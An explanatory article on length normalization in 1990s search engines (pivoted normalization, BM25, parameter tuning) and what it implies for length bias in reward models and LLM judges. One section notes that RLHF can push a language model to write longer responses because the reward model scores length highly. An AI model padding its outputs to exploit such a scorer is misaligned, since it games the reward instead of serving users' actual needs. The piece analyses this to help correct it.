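# Length normalization in search engines and what it offers reward models and LLM judges

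## What do search engines and reward models have in common when they score text?

Length normalization adjusts a document's score in a search engine to account for the document's length. Without it, long documents tend to rank above short ones whether or not they answer the query better. Researchers in information retrieval, the academic field behind search engines, worked on this problem in the 1990s. The same problem now arises when developers of large language models (LLMs) use other models to grade their models' text, because those grades also tend to rise with length.

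A reward model is trained on records of which responses people preferred, and it gives a response a numerical score. An LLM judge is an ordinary language model prompted to grade a response or choose between two. Both evaluate texts to determine which ranks highest, roughly as search engines did with documents thirty years ago.

### How a search engine scored a document

A typical search engine of the 1990s counted words. Term frequency is the number of times a query word occurs in a document, regardless of word order. *Term frequency and weighting*, a section of a retrieval textbook, points out that "Mary is quicker than John" and "John is quicker than Mary" are therefore identical when judged by their word counts.

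Some words tell a search engine more than others. In 1972 Karen Spärck Jones proposed giving rare words more weight, on the intuition (as Robertson, in *Understanding Inverse Document Frequency*, puts it) that a word found in many documents does little to discriminate between them. If a collection holds $N$ documents and $n_t$ of them contain the word $t$, the weight of the word is $\log(N/n_t)$. *Tf-idf weighting* (2008), from the same textbook, multiplies this weight by the term frequency and adds up the results over the words of the query:

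$$\text{Score}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\text{tf}_{t,d}\times\log\frac{N}{n_t}$$

Adding the scores of individual words makes sense if words occur independently. The chance that a random document contains two given words would then be the product of their separate chances, and taking logarithms turns that product into a sum. Robertson is clear that nobody really believes words are independent, but the assumption is a simplification that happens to work well.

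Now take the query "descale kettle" and two invented documents. Document A has 14 words:

> To descale a kettle, boil equal parts vinegar and water, wait an hour, rinse.

Document B has 47:

> Our new kettle is here. The kettle boils a liter of water in two minutes, keeps it warm for an hour and comes in red, blue and white. Each kettle has a three-year guarantee. We also sell toasters, mugs and tea. Descale your kettle now and then.

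Anyone who typed that query wants A. But A contains each query word once, for a raw count of 2, while B contains "kettle" four times and "descale" once, for a count of 5. B still ranks higher when each word is weighted by its rarity. Suppose the collection holds a million documents, of which 10,000 contain "kettle" and 100 contain "descale". With base-10 logarithms, the weights are 2 and 4, so A scores 6 and B scores 12.

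Many systems also damped the counts. A University of Cambridge lecture explains that ten occurrences of a word suggest more relevance than one, but not ten times more, so it replaces the raw count with $1+\log_{10}\text{tf}$. This lowers B's score to about 7.2, but B still ranks first.

Singhal, Buckley and Mitra gave two reasons for this in *Pivoted Document Length Normalization* (1996). Long documents repeat the same words, which raises term frequencies, as happens with "kettle" in B. They also contain more different words, so they match more of the query, sometimes by accident. B matches "descale" only because the shop had room to add a tip at the end. HathiTrust, a digital library, gives the real example of a 32-page guide to testing well water that uses the word "water" 200 times. On raw counts, dictionaries and other long reference works would still rank above it for the query "water".

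Dividing by length puts the two documents in the right order, since A gets 2/14, or about 0.14, and B gets 5/47, or about 0.11. But a document consisting only of the words "Descale kettle" would get 2/2, a perfect 1, even though it contains no useful information. The choice of divisor therefore matters. The number by which a search engine divides a document's term weights to allow for its length is usually called the normalization factor. Pivoted normalization, the method that gave the 1996 paper its title, adjusts how strongly that factor acts.

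### Relevance judgments and test collections

When a search covers a million documents, researchers can't easily see which ranking is better, so they need a record of right answers. This record consists of relevance judgments, which are human decisions about whether a document answers a query. A test collection is a fixed set of documents, queries and relevance judgments that anyone can use to compare search methods.

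The idea goes back to experiments that the librarian Cyril Cleverdon ran at Cranfield, England, in the 1960s, with 1,400 documents and 225 requests. According to *TREC*, a history in *Communications of the ACM*, by 1990 operators of commercial search systems doubted that results on such small collections would carry over to their own. The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has run since 1992, was created to address that doubt. Its standard collections hold 800,000 to a million documents and 50 queries.

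No one can judge a million documents for each of 50 queries, so TREC's judges look only at a pool, usually the top 100 documents from each participating system. Documents outside the pool count as not relevant. Researchers can reuse the judgments on systems that took no part in the original round, which lets them test a new formula without collecting new judgments. The same applies to a new length correction (any change to a score, or to how developers train it, that aims to remove an unjustified effect of length).

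The usual measure in this work is average precision. TREC's *Evaluation of Ranked Lists* defines precision as the proportion of retrieved documents that are relevant. Average precision for one query is the precision at the rank of each relevant document, averaged over all the relevant documents, with zero for any the system doesn't return. If a query has three relevant documents and a system returns only two of them, at ranks 1 and 4, the values are 1/1, 2/4 and 0, which average to 0.5.

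The measure is higher when relevant documents come earlier. In the kettle example, with A as the only relevant document, ranking by raw counts gives an average precision of 0.5, and dividing by length raises it to 1. A result on a single query doesn't mean much, though, because one system's values commonly run from 0.1 on some queries to 0.7 on others, according to *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results*. Researchers therefore report the mean over a set of queries.

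### Preference labels, reward models and judges

Relevance judgments rest on the assumption that a document is either relevant or not, and that a judge can tell which without looking at any other document. Robertson and Zaragoza (2009) state this assumption in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework* and admit that it is arguable. Reward models usually start from comparisons instead. An annotator sees a prompt with two responses and picks one, and that choice is recorded as a preference label.

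To get from choices to scores, developers generally use the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden strength $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of preferring one response over another depends on the difference in strength:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%.

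The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard way to build a reward model. Developers take a language model and add a small layer that turns its internal representation of the prompt and response into a single number. They then train the whole model to minimize $-\log\sigma(r_c-r_r)$ over the labeled pairs, where $r_c$ is the score of the response the annotator chose and $r_r$ is the score of the one the annotator rejected.

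This formula has no term for length, but a model trained with it can still learn to favor long responses. If annotators picked the longer response more often than not, for whatever reason, the model can lower its training loss by scoring long responses higher. Researchers have to measure the effect of length in a reward model because it comes from the data, whereas in a search engine it comes from how the scoring formula counts words and can be seen in the formula itself.

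An LLM judge needs no such training. Its prompt contains a question, one or two responses and some instructions, and the model writes a verdict. One influential prompt, for the chat benchmark MT-Bench, lists helpfulness, accuracy, depth and level of detail among its criteria. It also includes an instruction not to let response length influence the evaluation. This conflicts somewhat with the request for detail, since more detail usually takes more words. Developers use judges to compare finished models, and many also use them instead of human annotators to produce preference data.

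Reward scores have two main uses. The simpler is best-of-n selection: sample $n$ responses to the same prompt, score them all, keep the highest. The other is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which changes the language model itself. In the recipe for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, there were three steps:

1. Train a language model on about 10,000 examples of instructions with good responses.
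2. Train a reward model on preference labels, for which OpenAI used 33,000 prompts.
3. Have the language model answer another 31,000 prompts, score its responses with the reward model, and update it so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

A penalty usually keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started. Newer training recipes have many more stages, some of which use problems with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics. Reward models are still used for qualities that no program can check, and it is hardest to say how long a good answer should be when judging those qualities.

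### The correspondence, and two places where it fails

The parallel between search and reward modeling is not new. Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization*, treat the prompt as a query and the set of all possible responses as the collection. The language model then plays the part of a retriever, which fetches candidates, and the reward model that of a reranker, a slower and more exact program that puts the candidates in order. Best-of-n selection is the two in sequence. Their purpose was to borrow training methods from search, and length correction was not among the techniques they brought over. For questions of length the useful part of the mapping is this:

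| Search engine | Reward model or LLM judge |
|---|---|
| Query | Prompt |
| Document | Response |
| Relevance judgment | Preference label |
| Ranking of documents by score | Selection of a response by score or verdict |

Jin and colleagues acknowledge that a search reranker and retriever both measure how well a text matches the query, whereas a reward model's scores may also reflect preferences about style. A preference for long answers could well be one of them.

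Two other differences matter more for anyone who wants to move a length correction from search to reward models.

Unlike search scores, reward scores have no natural zero. A document with none of the query words gets a search score of 0, and dividing by a normalization factor pulls a score toward that point. In the Bradley-Terry model, only differences between scores count, so a developer can add any constant to every score without changing the predicted preferences. But adding a constant can change which response wins after division by length. Suppose a short response scores 2 and a response twice as long scores 3. Dividing by relative length gives 2 and 1.5, so the short one wins. Subtracting 5 from both original scores leaves the reward model's predictions unchanged, but the scores become −3 and −2. Division now gives −3 and −1, so the long one wins. Developers therefore can't simply copy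 the search formula, because the same correction can produce opposite results on equivalent reward models.

The other difference is where the texts come from. The newswire articles in TREC's collections existed before the search engines ranked them and were written without a ranking formula in mind. In RLHF, the language model produces the responses, and training pushes it toward whatever the reward model scores highly. If longer responses score higher, the model can learn to write more. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, warn that training can amplify a reward model's biases for this reason. A correction that works on a fixed set of texts may therefore fail once a model trains against the corrected score.

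### What counts as length bias

Longer text sometimes deserves a higher score. A request for a week's meal plan needs more words than a request for the capital of Peru, and even when two responses answer the same prompt, one is sometimes longer because it covers something the other left out. Length bias is the part of the link between length and score that differences in quality do not justify.

Amit Singhal and colleagues built the same distinction into their search method. They aimed to make the chance of retrieving a document of a given length match the chance that a document of that length is relevant, rather than give all lengths an equal chance of retrieval. If long documents are relevant more often, a good system should return them more often.

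The same definition applies to preferences. Suppose careful annotators, judging only on the merits, would choose the longer of two responses 60% of the time, and a reward model scores the longer one higher 75% of the time. The model's length bias is the difference, 15 points. Lowering the model's rate to 50% would replace this with a 10-point bias toward shorter responses.

In practice the 60% is the hard number to get, and some methods avoid the need for it by assumption. Huang and colleagues write the observed reward as a sum,

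$$r(x)=r^*(x)+b(|x|)$$

where $x$ is the prompt together with its response, $r^*$ is the underlying reward that they want to recover, and $b$ is a bias term that depends only on $|x|$, the length of the response in characters. To estimate $b$ they assume that, for any two lengths, the true difference in quality averages out to zero over the dataset. On that assumption the right figure is always 50%, and any average rise of the score with length counts as bias. That may be about right for some sets of prompts and clearly wrong for others. The same holds in search, where the link between length and relevance depends on the collection: *Pivoted normalized document length* gives the example of a company's answers to frequently asked questions, where length may have very little to do with relevance.

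## How did search researchers measure and correct the effect of length?

With enough relevance judgments, researchers can measure, rather than assume, how relevance varies with document length in a collection. Amit Singhal and colleagues at Cornell University did this for Smart, the university's experimental search system. They found that Smart's existing length correction, cosine normalization, was too strong.

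Cosine normalization divides a document's term weights by

$$\sqrt{w_1^2+w_2^2+\dots+w_t^2}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of the document's $i$-th word and $t$ is the number of different words in it. This factor grows when words repeat, because the individual weights rise. It also grows when a document contains more different words, because the sum has more terms. It therefore works against both advantages of long documents at once. In the kettle example, with damped counts as the weights, the factor is 3.7 for the 14-word document A and 6.6 for the 47-word document B. Their scores of 6 and 7.2 become 1.6 and 1.1, so A moves to the top.

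### Comparing two curves

The Cornell group used the 741,856 documents on the first two TREC disks and fifty queries, numbers 151 to 200. TREC's judges had found 9,805 relevant documents for these queries, counting a document once for each query it was relevant to. The researchers sorted the collection by length in bytes and divided it into 741 bins of 1,000 documents each and a final bin of the 856 longest. They then plotted the share of the 9,805 relevant documents in each bin against the bin's median length to get the relevance curve.

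It matters that the bins are of equal size. Suppose one bin contains 26 of the relevant documents and another contains 13. Each bin holds 1,000 documents, and there are fifty queries, so each offers the same 50,000 chances for a document to be relevant to a query. A document from the first bin is therefore twice as likely to be relevant. In symbols, by Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{relevant}\mid\text{bin }i)=\frac{P(\text{bin }i\mid\text{relevant})\;P(\text{relevant})}{P(\text{bin }i)}$$

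The curve shows $P(\text{bin }i\mid\text{relevant})$. Every bin holds the same number of documents except the last, which is slightly smaller, so $P(\text{bin }i)$ is nearly constant and the curve is roughly proportional to the chance of relevance at each length. If the researchers had instead cut the collection at every thousand bytes, the bins for the most common lengths would have contained many relevant documents simply because they contained many documents.

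For the second curve, the retrieval curve, Smart returned its top 1,000 documents for each query, and the researchers counted these 50,000 documents by bin in the same way. There were five times as many retrieved documents as relevant ones, but the two curves are comparable because each shows shares that add up to 100%. The average bin contained only about 13 relevant documents, so the raw points were noisy. To smooth them, the researchers merged each run of 24 neighboring bins into one point, which left 31 points per curve.

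The group wanted the two curves to coincide. Matching curves don't guarantee good results, because a system could still return the wrong documents of each length. The group hypothesized only that, other things being equal, a system with closer curves would rank documents better, and they could test that using average precision.

With cosine normalization, the curves did not match. Short documents made up a larger share of what Smart retrieved than of what was relevant, and long documents a smaller share. Researchers had suspected for some time that cosine normalization favored short documents, and this measurement supported them, assuming the relevance judgments were fair to all lengths. A search engine with no length correction ranks long documents too high, but Smart's existing correction had overcorrected, so the new one had to rank long documents higher.

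### Tilting the factor about a pivot

A larger normalization factor lowers a document's score, so Smart needed smaller factors for long documents and larger ones for short documents. The two curves cross at a length called the pivot, where the factor was already right.

The simplest adjustment is a straight line. Let $N$ be the old factor and $N'$ the new one, and let "pivot" stand for the value of the old factor at the crossing point. The line should leave the factor unchanged there, and elsewhere it should multiply the distance from the pivot by a constant, the slope:

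$$N'-\text{pivot}=\text{slope}\times(N-\text{pivot})$$

Rearranging gives the formula in the 1996 paper:

$$N'=(1-\text{slope})\times\text{pivot}+\text{slope}\times N$$

A slope of 1 keeps the old factor, and a slope of 0 turns the correction off by giving every document the same factor. Slopes between 0 and 1 weaken the correction, as Smart needed, and a slope above 1 would strengthen a correction that was too weak. For collections where the relation is too complex for a straight line, *Pivoted normalized document length* suggests using length as one of the inputs to a scoring function that a program learns from data.

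The formula appears to need two numbers, but only one of them affects the ranking. A term weight $w$ becomes $w/N'$. Multiplying every term weight in the collection by $(1-\text{slope})\times\text{pivot}$ scales all scores equally and so leaves the order of the documents alone. The result is

$$\frac{w}{1+cN},\qquad c=\frac{\text{slope}}{(1-\text{slope})\times\text{pivot}}$$

The slope and pivot affect the ranking only through $c$, so a change in the slope can offset any change in the pivot. The average cosine factor in the TREC collection was 13.36. With this as the pivot, a slope of 0.75 gives a $c$ of about 0.22. A pivot of 20 with a slope of about 0.82 gives the same $c$, and so the same ranking for every query.

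Nobody has to find the crossing point exactly, then. The researchers set the pivot to the average of the old factor and searched only for the slope. Dividing the formula by that average gives its most readable version:

$$(1-\text{slope})+\text{slope}\times\frac{N}{\text{average }N}$$

A document with an average factor now gets exactly 1, so its term weights don't change. With a slope of 0.75, a document with half the average factor gets 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625, and one with twice the average gets 0.25 + 0.75 × 2 = 1.75. Cosine normalization would give them 0.5 and 2. Relative to a document with an average factor, the change from cosine normalization lowers the short document's score by 20% and raises the long document's by about 14%.

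After this simplification, the calculation no longer uses the two curves. The researchers used them to see which way the old correction erred, and drew them again afterwards to check the new one. They chose the slope by trying several values and comparing average precision.

### Finding the slope, and moving it to other queries and collections

Amit Singhal and colleagues tried five slopes on the original fifty queries and on another 150. These are the average precisions:

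| Slope | Queries 151–200 | Queries 1–150 |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine normalization alone | 0.2840 | 0.3063 |
| 0.60 | 0.3024 | 0.3405 |
| 0.65 | 0.3097 | 0.3427 |
| 0.70 | 0.3144 | 0.3427 |
| 0.75 | 0.3171 | 0.3411 |
| 0.80 | 0.3162 | 0.3375 |

On queries 151–200, the best slope was 0.75, which raised average precision by 11.7%. Much of the gain seems to come from ranking relevant documents higher. At a slope of 0.60, Smart returned fewer relevant documents than with cosine normalization alone (6,342 against 6,526), yet average precision was 6.5% higher. At 0.75, it returned 6,629, only slightly more than with cosine normalization alone.

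The 11.7% gain is slightly inflated because the researchers chose the slope on the same queries they used to measure the gain. They also tested the best slope for queries 1–150, which was 0.70, on queries 151–200. It gave a gain of 10.7%, one percentage point less than the slope chosen on those queries. The gain also changes little near its peak, and every slope from 0.65 to 0.80 gives at least 9% on both query sets.

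Next they looked separately at the five parts of the TREC collection: Associated Press articles, Wall Street Journal articles, computer magazines, the Federal Register and abstracts from the US Department of Energy. The relevance curves for these parts and the whole collection differed widely, but in all six cases cosine normalization returned short documents too often and long ones too rarely. A slope of 0.70 improved average precision in every case, by up to about 22%. The slope learned on one collection was within 5% of the best value for each of the others.

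The researchers concluded that a slope trained on one collection would work on new ones. Their evidence is good for new queries but weaker for new collections, because the five parts came from the same disks as the training data and most contain professionally edited text. Dimmick and Smith's *Improving Weighting Schemes* describes efforts at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to derive a ranking formula with a single parameter that users could set once for many collections.

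### Cosine factor, unique words or bytes

With the new slope, the retrieval curve lay much closer to the relevance curve, except for the longest documents. The system now retrieved documents of more than 20,000 bytes, over six times the average size, much too often. Cosine normalization had already favored these documents slightly, and the pivoted version favored them strongly.

The cosine factor causes this because it grows slowly. If every word in a document occurred once, each weight would be 1 and the factor would be the square root of the number of different words. Most words in a document occur only once, and damping keeps the weights of the others close to 1. Document B in the kettle example has 39 different words, whose square root is 6.2, and its actual factor is 6.6. Across the TREC documents, the factor grew roughly as the number of different words to the power 0.6.

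The chance of matching a query grows faster than the cosine factor. If the vocabulary has $V$ words and a document contains $k$ of them, the document contains a randomly chosen word with probability $k/V$. Ten times as many different words means ten times the chance of a match, while the cosine factor only quadruples. The gap is small enough to ignore for most documents but not for the longest, and a tilt in favor of long documents makes it worse.

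The researchers therefore kept the formula but replaced the cosine factor with the number of unique terms, meaning different words, in the document. For the pivot they again used the average, about 108 unique terms per document.

This handles accidental matches but does nothing about repetition, so they changed the term frequency part as well:

$$\frac{1+\log(\text{tf})}{1+\log(\text{average tf in the document})}$$

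A word that occurs as often as the document's average word gets a weight of 1. Some systems already divided by the frequency of the document's most frequent word, but the paper argues against this with an example. Suppose two documents each use the query word five times. In the first, all the other words occur once, and in the second, every word occurs five times. The first is probably more interesting. Dividing by the average gives the query word more weight there, while dividing by the maximum gives it the same weight in both documents.

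The third measure was the size of the document in bytes, which is useful for scanned pages. Software that reads scanned text makes mistakes, so "kettle" may turn up as "kett1e" or "ketfle". Each new misspelling counts as another unique term but hardly changes the size in bytes. Repeated words also add to the byte size, so repetition needs no separate correction.

On clean text, with queries 151–200, the measures compare as follows:

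| Length measure | Average, used as pivot | Best slope | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine factor, no pivoting | – | – | 0.2840 |
| Cosine factor | 13.36 | 0.75 | 0.3171 |
| Unique terms | about 108 | 0.25 | 0.3361 |
| Bytes | 2,730 | 0.30 | 0.3277 |

Normalizing by the number of unique terms did best, scoring 18.3% above plain cosine normalization and 6% above the pivoted cosine factor. Some of that 6% may come from the new treatment of term frequency, which was introduced at the same time. Normalizing by byte size came within 2.5% of the best result, but it returned very long documents too rarely, a problem that later became known in other formulas too. A milder version, which raised byte size to the power 0.8 or 0.6 and used a higher slope, gained less than 1%.

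The best slopes in the table differ because the measures grow with length at different rates. A slope of 0.75 suits a measure that grows slowly, and 0.25 suits one that grows quickly, so anyone who changes the measure has to find the slope again.

Beyond that, the choice of unit seems to matter little. Robertson and Zaragoza note that when a formula uses length only relative to the average, counting characters, words or unique terms gives very similar results. The count needn't be exact either. Lucene, the open-source library behind much of the world's search software, stores each document's length in a single byte, so it distinguishes only 256 lengths. *Which BM25 Do You Mean?* (Kamphuis, de Vries and colleagues, 2020) compared this with exact lengths on three newspaper collections and found no significant difference. On one collection the average precisions were 0.2531 and 0.2533. *Lighting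 the Way for BRIGHT* (2025) reports slightly better results on average with the rounded lengths. Exact lengths helped a little where documents were similar in length, but rounding often helped in collections with a few very long documents, because it reduced the penalty on them.

### The same correction in BM25

Most search software that matches words now uses BM25, a formula that came out of Okapi, another experimental system of the 1990s. For each query word in a document, BM25 multiplies the word's rarity weight by

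$$\frac{\text{tf}}{k_1B+\text{tf}},\qquad B=(1-b)+b\times\frac{\text{document length}}{\text{average length}}$$

$B$ is the same pivoted factor, with the average length as the pivot and $b$ as the slope. At $b=0.75$, it is again 0.625 for a document of half the average length and 1.75 for one of twice the average length. The other parameter, $k_1$, controls how quickly further occurrences of a word stop adding to the score.

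The one real difference is that pivoted normalization divides the finished term weight by the length factor, whereas BM25 applies the factor to the count of a word's occurrences before that count's effect levels off. BM25's length penalty therefore depends on $k_1$ as well as $b$. For a word that occurs three times, with $k_1=0.9$ and $b=0.4$, the fraction is 0.77 in a document of average length and 0.70 in one twice as long, a loss of 8%. With $k_1=25$ and $b=1$, doubling the length cuts the fraction by 47%.

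The theory behind BM25 gives no values for $b$ and $k_1$. According to Robertson and Zaragoza, many experiments suggest that a $b$ between 0.5 and 0.8 and a $k_1$ between 1.2 and 2 are reasonable in many circumstances, though the best values vary with the type of documents and queries.

### Grid search on judged queries

The standard improvement is to repeat the Cornell group's procedure with more values. Researchers compute average precision or another measure on a test collection for every combination of $b$ and $k_1$ on a grid, and keep the combination that scores best.

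Robertson and Zaragoza describe a search that takes less computation and tunes one parameter at a time. It divides the current range into equal parts, computes the measure at each boundary and centers the next range on the boundary with the best result. The next range is slightly narrower if that boundary was inside the old range and wider if it was at an edge. The narrowing has to be gradual because average precision has many small local peaks, and a search that narrows too quickly can end at the wrong one.

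The main expense is having people judge the results of many queries, and the values this produces may not suit another collection. Robertson and Zaragoza think the expense is justified only for collections such as the web, large corporate archives, or valuable news and help sites.

The best setting also depends on the measure. *GreekBarRetrieval* (2026), which presents a test collection for Greek law, tried a range of values for both parameters and kept those that placed the largest share of relevant documents in the top 100. That share rose from 0.36 to 0.41, but mean average precision fell from 0.09 to 0.07. The 0.41 is an upper bound on what this tuning can achieve, because the values were chosen on the full benchmark, with no queries held back.

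### What the defaults cost

Many people use BM25 without tuning it. Apache Lucene's documentation, *Class BM25Similarity*, lists defaults of $k_1=1.2$ and $b=0.75$. Anserini, a research toolkit built on Lucene, uses 0.9 and 0.4, according to Kamphuis and colleagues, who also complain that researchers often leave the settings out of their papers. *Dhara Bench* (2026), a new test collection on Indian knowledge systems, still runs BM25 at 0.9 and 0.4 without tuning. Fixed settings are useful in a benchmark because they prevent anyone from fitting the baseline to the test questions.

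BM25's default settings often perform almost as well as tuned ones. *Latent Terms* (2026) applies BM25 to "words" that a program extracts from a neural search model. Tuning raised its average score over 14 datasets from 0.527 to 0.536, on a measure that rewards relevant documents near the top of the first ten results. Tuning made no difference on three of the datasets.

Long documents are another matter. Meng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research*, gave an AI agent 830 hard questions and a BM25 search tool over about 100,000 web pages, which averaged nearly 8,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). They varied how BM25 handled length:

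| BM25 setting | Share of needed documents found | Share of questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Default: $k_1=0.9$, $b=0.4$ | 0.366 | 0.259 |
| $k_1=3.8$, $b=0.87$ | 0.601 | 0.443 |
| $k_1=10$, $b=1$ | 0.647 | 0.506 |
| Default, indexing only the first 512 tokens of each page | 0.642 | 0.513 |

The last setting removes most of the variation in length instead of correcting for it, and it works about as well as the best correction. This suggests that length is the main problem with the default. Meng and colleagues warn that they chose $k_1=10$ and $b=1$ using the test questions, because there were no others. The values in the row above that one avoid this problem because they came from work on a different collection, and they still raised the share of correct answers by 71%.

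In *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026) found much the same on these web pages with a stronger agent. On 100 questions, raising $k_1$ from 0.9 to 25 and $b$ from 0.4 to 1 increased the share of correct answers from 64% to 82%. Both studies changed the two parameters together, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from $b$ alone. But a high $k_1$ also makes length count for more, as the example with three occurrences shows.

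In 1996 the old length correction had been too strong for the collection, and here the default was too weak. Researchers need relevance judgments to tell whether an inherited setting corrects too much or too little.

### Tuning without new judgments

Most organizations have no relevance judgments for their own documents. He and Ounis (2005), in *Term Frequency Normalisation Tuning for BM25 and DFR Models*, tried to transfer a more general quantity than a slope from one collection to another. They reasoned that the same $b$ has a larger effect in a collection whose document lengths vary more. So they measured how unevenly a given $b$ treats the documents of a collection, called this the "normalisation effect", and assumed that its best value is the same for every collection.

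The calculation for BM25 goes like this:

1. Take the documents that contain at least one word of a query, sort them by length and divide them into 1,000 equal bins. Each bin counts as one document with the bin's average length.
2. For each bin $d$, compute the fraction of a word count that survives the correction, which is $T_d=1/B$.
3. Divide each $T_d$ by the largest one, which belongs to the shortest documents, and take the variance of the results over all bins.
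4. Divide this variance by the highest value it reaches for any $b$. Give the result a plus sign if the variance is still rising at the chosen $b$, and a minus sign if it is falling.

The sign is necessary because the variance rises and then falls. At $b=0$ every $T_d$ equals 1 and the variance is zero. As $b$ grows, the values for short and long documents move apart. At high $b$, the few shortest documents have such large fractions that nearly all the others are close to zero, and the variance drops again. In He and Ounis's collections, the variance peaked at values of $b$ between 0.49 and 0.69.

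They trained on the same two TREC disks as the Cornell group, with 150 judged queries. For short queries, the best $b$ was 0.35, where the effect was +0.857. For a new collection, they then looked for the $b$ that produced the same effect. This step uses no relevance judgments, though the +0.857 target came from judged queries.

It does need queries, because the effect depends on which documents match. He and Ounis generated 200 artificial queries for each collection. Their program picked a random word, ranked the documents containing it and extracted the most informative words from the top ten. It then repeated the process starting from the most informative of those words, so that the final query wasn't built from a junk word. These queries gave almost the same settings as real ones. On a collection of web pages called WT2G, artificial short queries led to a $b$ of 0.30 and real ones to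 0.27. The tuning took between 2 and 16 minutes on a 1.4 GHz processor, once for each collection and type of query.

The results depended heavily on query length. Compared with the default $b$ of 0.75, tuning for short queries raised mean average precision by 4.8% on newspaper and government text and by 21.5% and 13.0% on two collections of web pages. For long queries the gains were at most 1.2%, which is unsurprising because the best $b$ for long queries in the training data was already 0.75. Much of the improvement on short queries may therefore come from replacing a default that didn't suit them, which carrying over 0.35 would also have done.

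One of their comparisons does isolate the effect of the transfer. For PL2, a different ranking formula, they had no published default for medium-length queries, so they used the best setting from the training collection as the baseline. Adjusting that setting through the normalisation effect changed mean average precision by −1.0%, +3.5% and +5.4% on the three new collections. So the method improves results on web pages, but by much less than the largest reported gains.

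The method's weakness is its assumption that one value is best everywhere. It sets $b$ from the lengths of documents in the new collection, without using any information about which are relevant. Two collections with identical lengths would get the same $b$, even if long documents were usually the best answers in one and usually irrelevant in the other.

Cummins and O'Riordan (2012), in *A Constraint to Automatically Regulate Document-Length Normalisation*, objected to the amount of computation the method needs, since it has to analyze every document that contains a query word. They used the length of the query instead. On WT2G, they found that the best $b$ was 0.2 for short keyword queries and 0.6 for long, wordy ones. They explain this with two documents that have equal scores but different lengths. If a word that neither document contains is added to the query, the longer document's score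 should drop further. It had more opportunity to include the word, so the word's absence is stronger evidence that the document is off topic. Every added word creates another such opportunity, so longer queries need a stronger length correction.

To account for this, they multiply each document's length by the probability that a random document contains at least one of the query's words. For "descale kettle", with the word frequencies assumed earlier, that probability is about 1%. At a slope of 0.2, documents of half and twice the average length get factors of 0.801 and 0.804, so the correction almost disappears. For a long query with several common words, the probability is close to 1, so the correction applies at nearly full strength.

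Cummins and O'Riordan tested this with a later version of pivoted normalization that measures length in words. These are the mean average precisions for short keyword queries:

| Collection | Default slope of 0.2 | Slope tuned on the judgments | Automatic adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal articles | 0.2243 | 0.2402 | 0.2407 |
| WT2G web pages | 0.1916 | 0.2633 | 0.2760 |

Tuning the slope added 7% on newspaper articles, which fits the 1996 finding that the exact value matters little. It added 37% on web pages, so the default slope had not worked well there. With long, wordy queries on the same pages, it added only 6%. The automatic adjustment used no judgments and still slightly beat the tuned slope on both collections for short queries, probably because it can vary the correction by query, while tuning sets one slope for all queries.

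## How can a score tell padding from wider coverage?

The pivot and slope give all documents of the same length the same adjustment, but documents can be long for different reasons. Robertson and Walker (1994), in *Some Simple Effective Approximations to the 2–Poisson Model for Probabilistic Weighted Retrieval*, described two extreme cases. Under the verbosity hypothesis, a long document covers the same material as a short one in more words. Under the scope hypothesis, a long document covers more material, and at the extreme it is several unrelated short documents joined together. They expected real collections to contain a mixture, and noticed that some long news items in TREC's collection read just like short items strung together.

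The two hypotheses call for different corrections. Suppose an article doubles in length. If the author only padded it, each query word appears about twice as often although the article is no more relevant, so a search engine should halve the counts. If the new half is about something else, the counts of the query words stay the same, and halving them would throw away real evidence.

Most long documents probably combine padding with wider coverage, which is the argument for a partial correction. Suppose a document is four times the average length because it is twice as wordy as usual and covers twice as much. The wordiness doubles its word counts, so the right divisor is 2. A pivoted factor with a slope of one third gives that value, since 2/3 + 1/3 × 4 = 2. But it also gives 2 for a document that reached the same length by padding alone, which needs a divisor of 4, and for one that reached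 it by coverage alone, which needs 1. A partial correction can therefore be right on average and still wrong for most documents.

### From word counts to BM25

Robertson and Walker treated the number of times a word occurs in a document as evidence of whether the document is about the concept the word names, which cannot be observed directly. In their model, a word's occurrences follow a Poisson distribution (the pattern of random events that happen at a steady average rate), with a higher average in documents about the concept than in others. The model's exact weight for a word depends on four numbers that nobody can observe directly, so they kept only the weight's general shape. It is zero when the word is absent, rises with each occurrence and then levels off, because even a very high count can at most show that the document is about the concept.

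A simple function with this shape is

$$\frac{\text{tf}}{k_1+\text{tf}}$$

which multiplies the word's rarity weight. The constant $k_1$ is the count at which a word earns half of its full weight. With $k_1=1$, one occurrence earns 50%, two earn 67% and ten earn 91%.

This function doesn't depend on document length. Robertson and Walker used it in the formula BM15 (BM stands for "best match"). For a second formula, BM11, they adopted the verbosity hypothesis and multiplied $k_1$ by the document's length relative to the average. A word then has to occur twice as often in a document of twice the average length to get the same weight as in one of average length.

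BM25 multiplies $k_1$ by the pivoted factor $(1-b)+b\,L/\bar L$, where $L$ is the document's length and $\bar L$ is the average length. The parameter $b$ controls how much of a document's extra length the formula treats as padding. With $b=0$, BM25 handles term counts as BM15 does, and with $b=1$, as BM11 does. Robertson and Zaragoza justify the values in between by noting that both verbosity and wider scope make documents longer, and they call the result soft normalization.

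Document B from the kettle example, the 47-word advertisement, shows the effect. It contains "kettle" four times and "descale" once. Keep the rarity weights of 2 and 4, set $k_1$ to 1.2 and suppose that the average document has 23.5 words, which makes B twice the average length. The last column gives the score of document A, the 14-word instructions:

| $b$ | Points from "kettle" | Points from "descale" | Score of B | Score of A |
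|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.54 | 1.82 | 3.36 | 2.73 |
| 0.75 | 1.31 | 1.29 | 2.60 | 3.27 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.18 | 2.43 | 3.50 |

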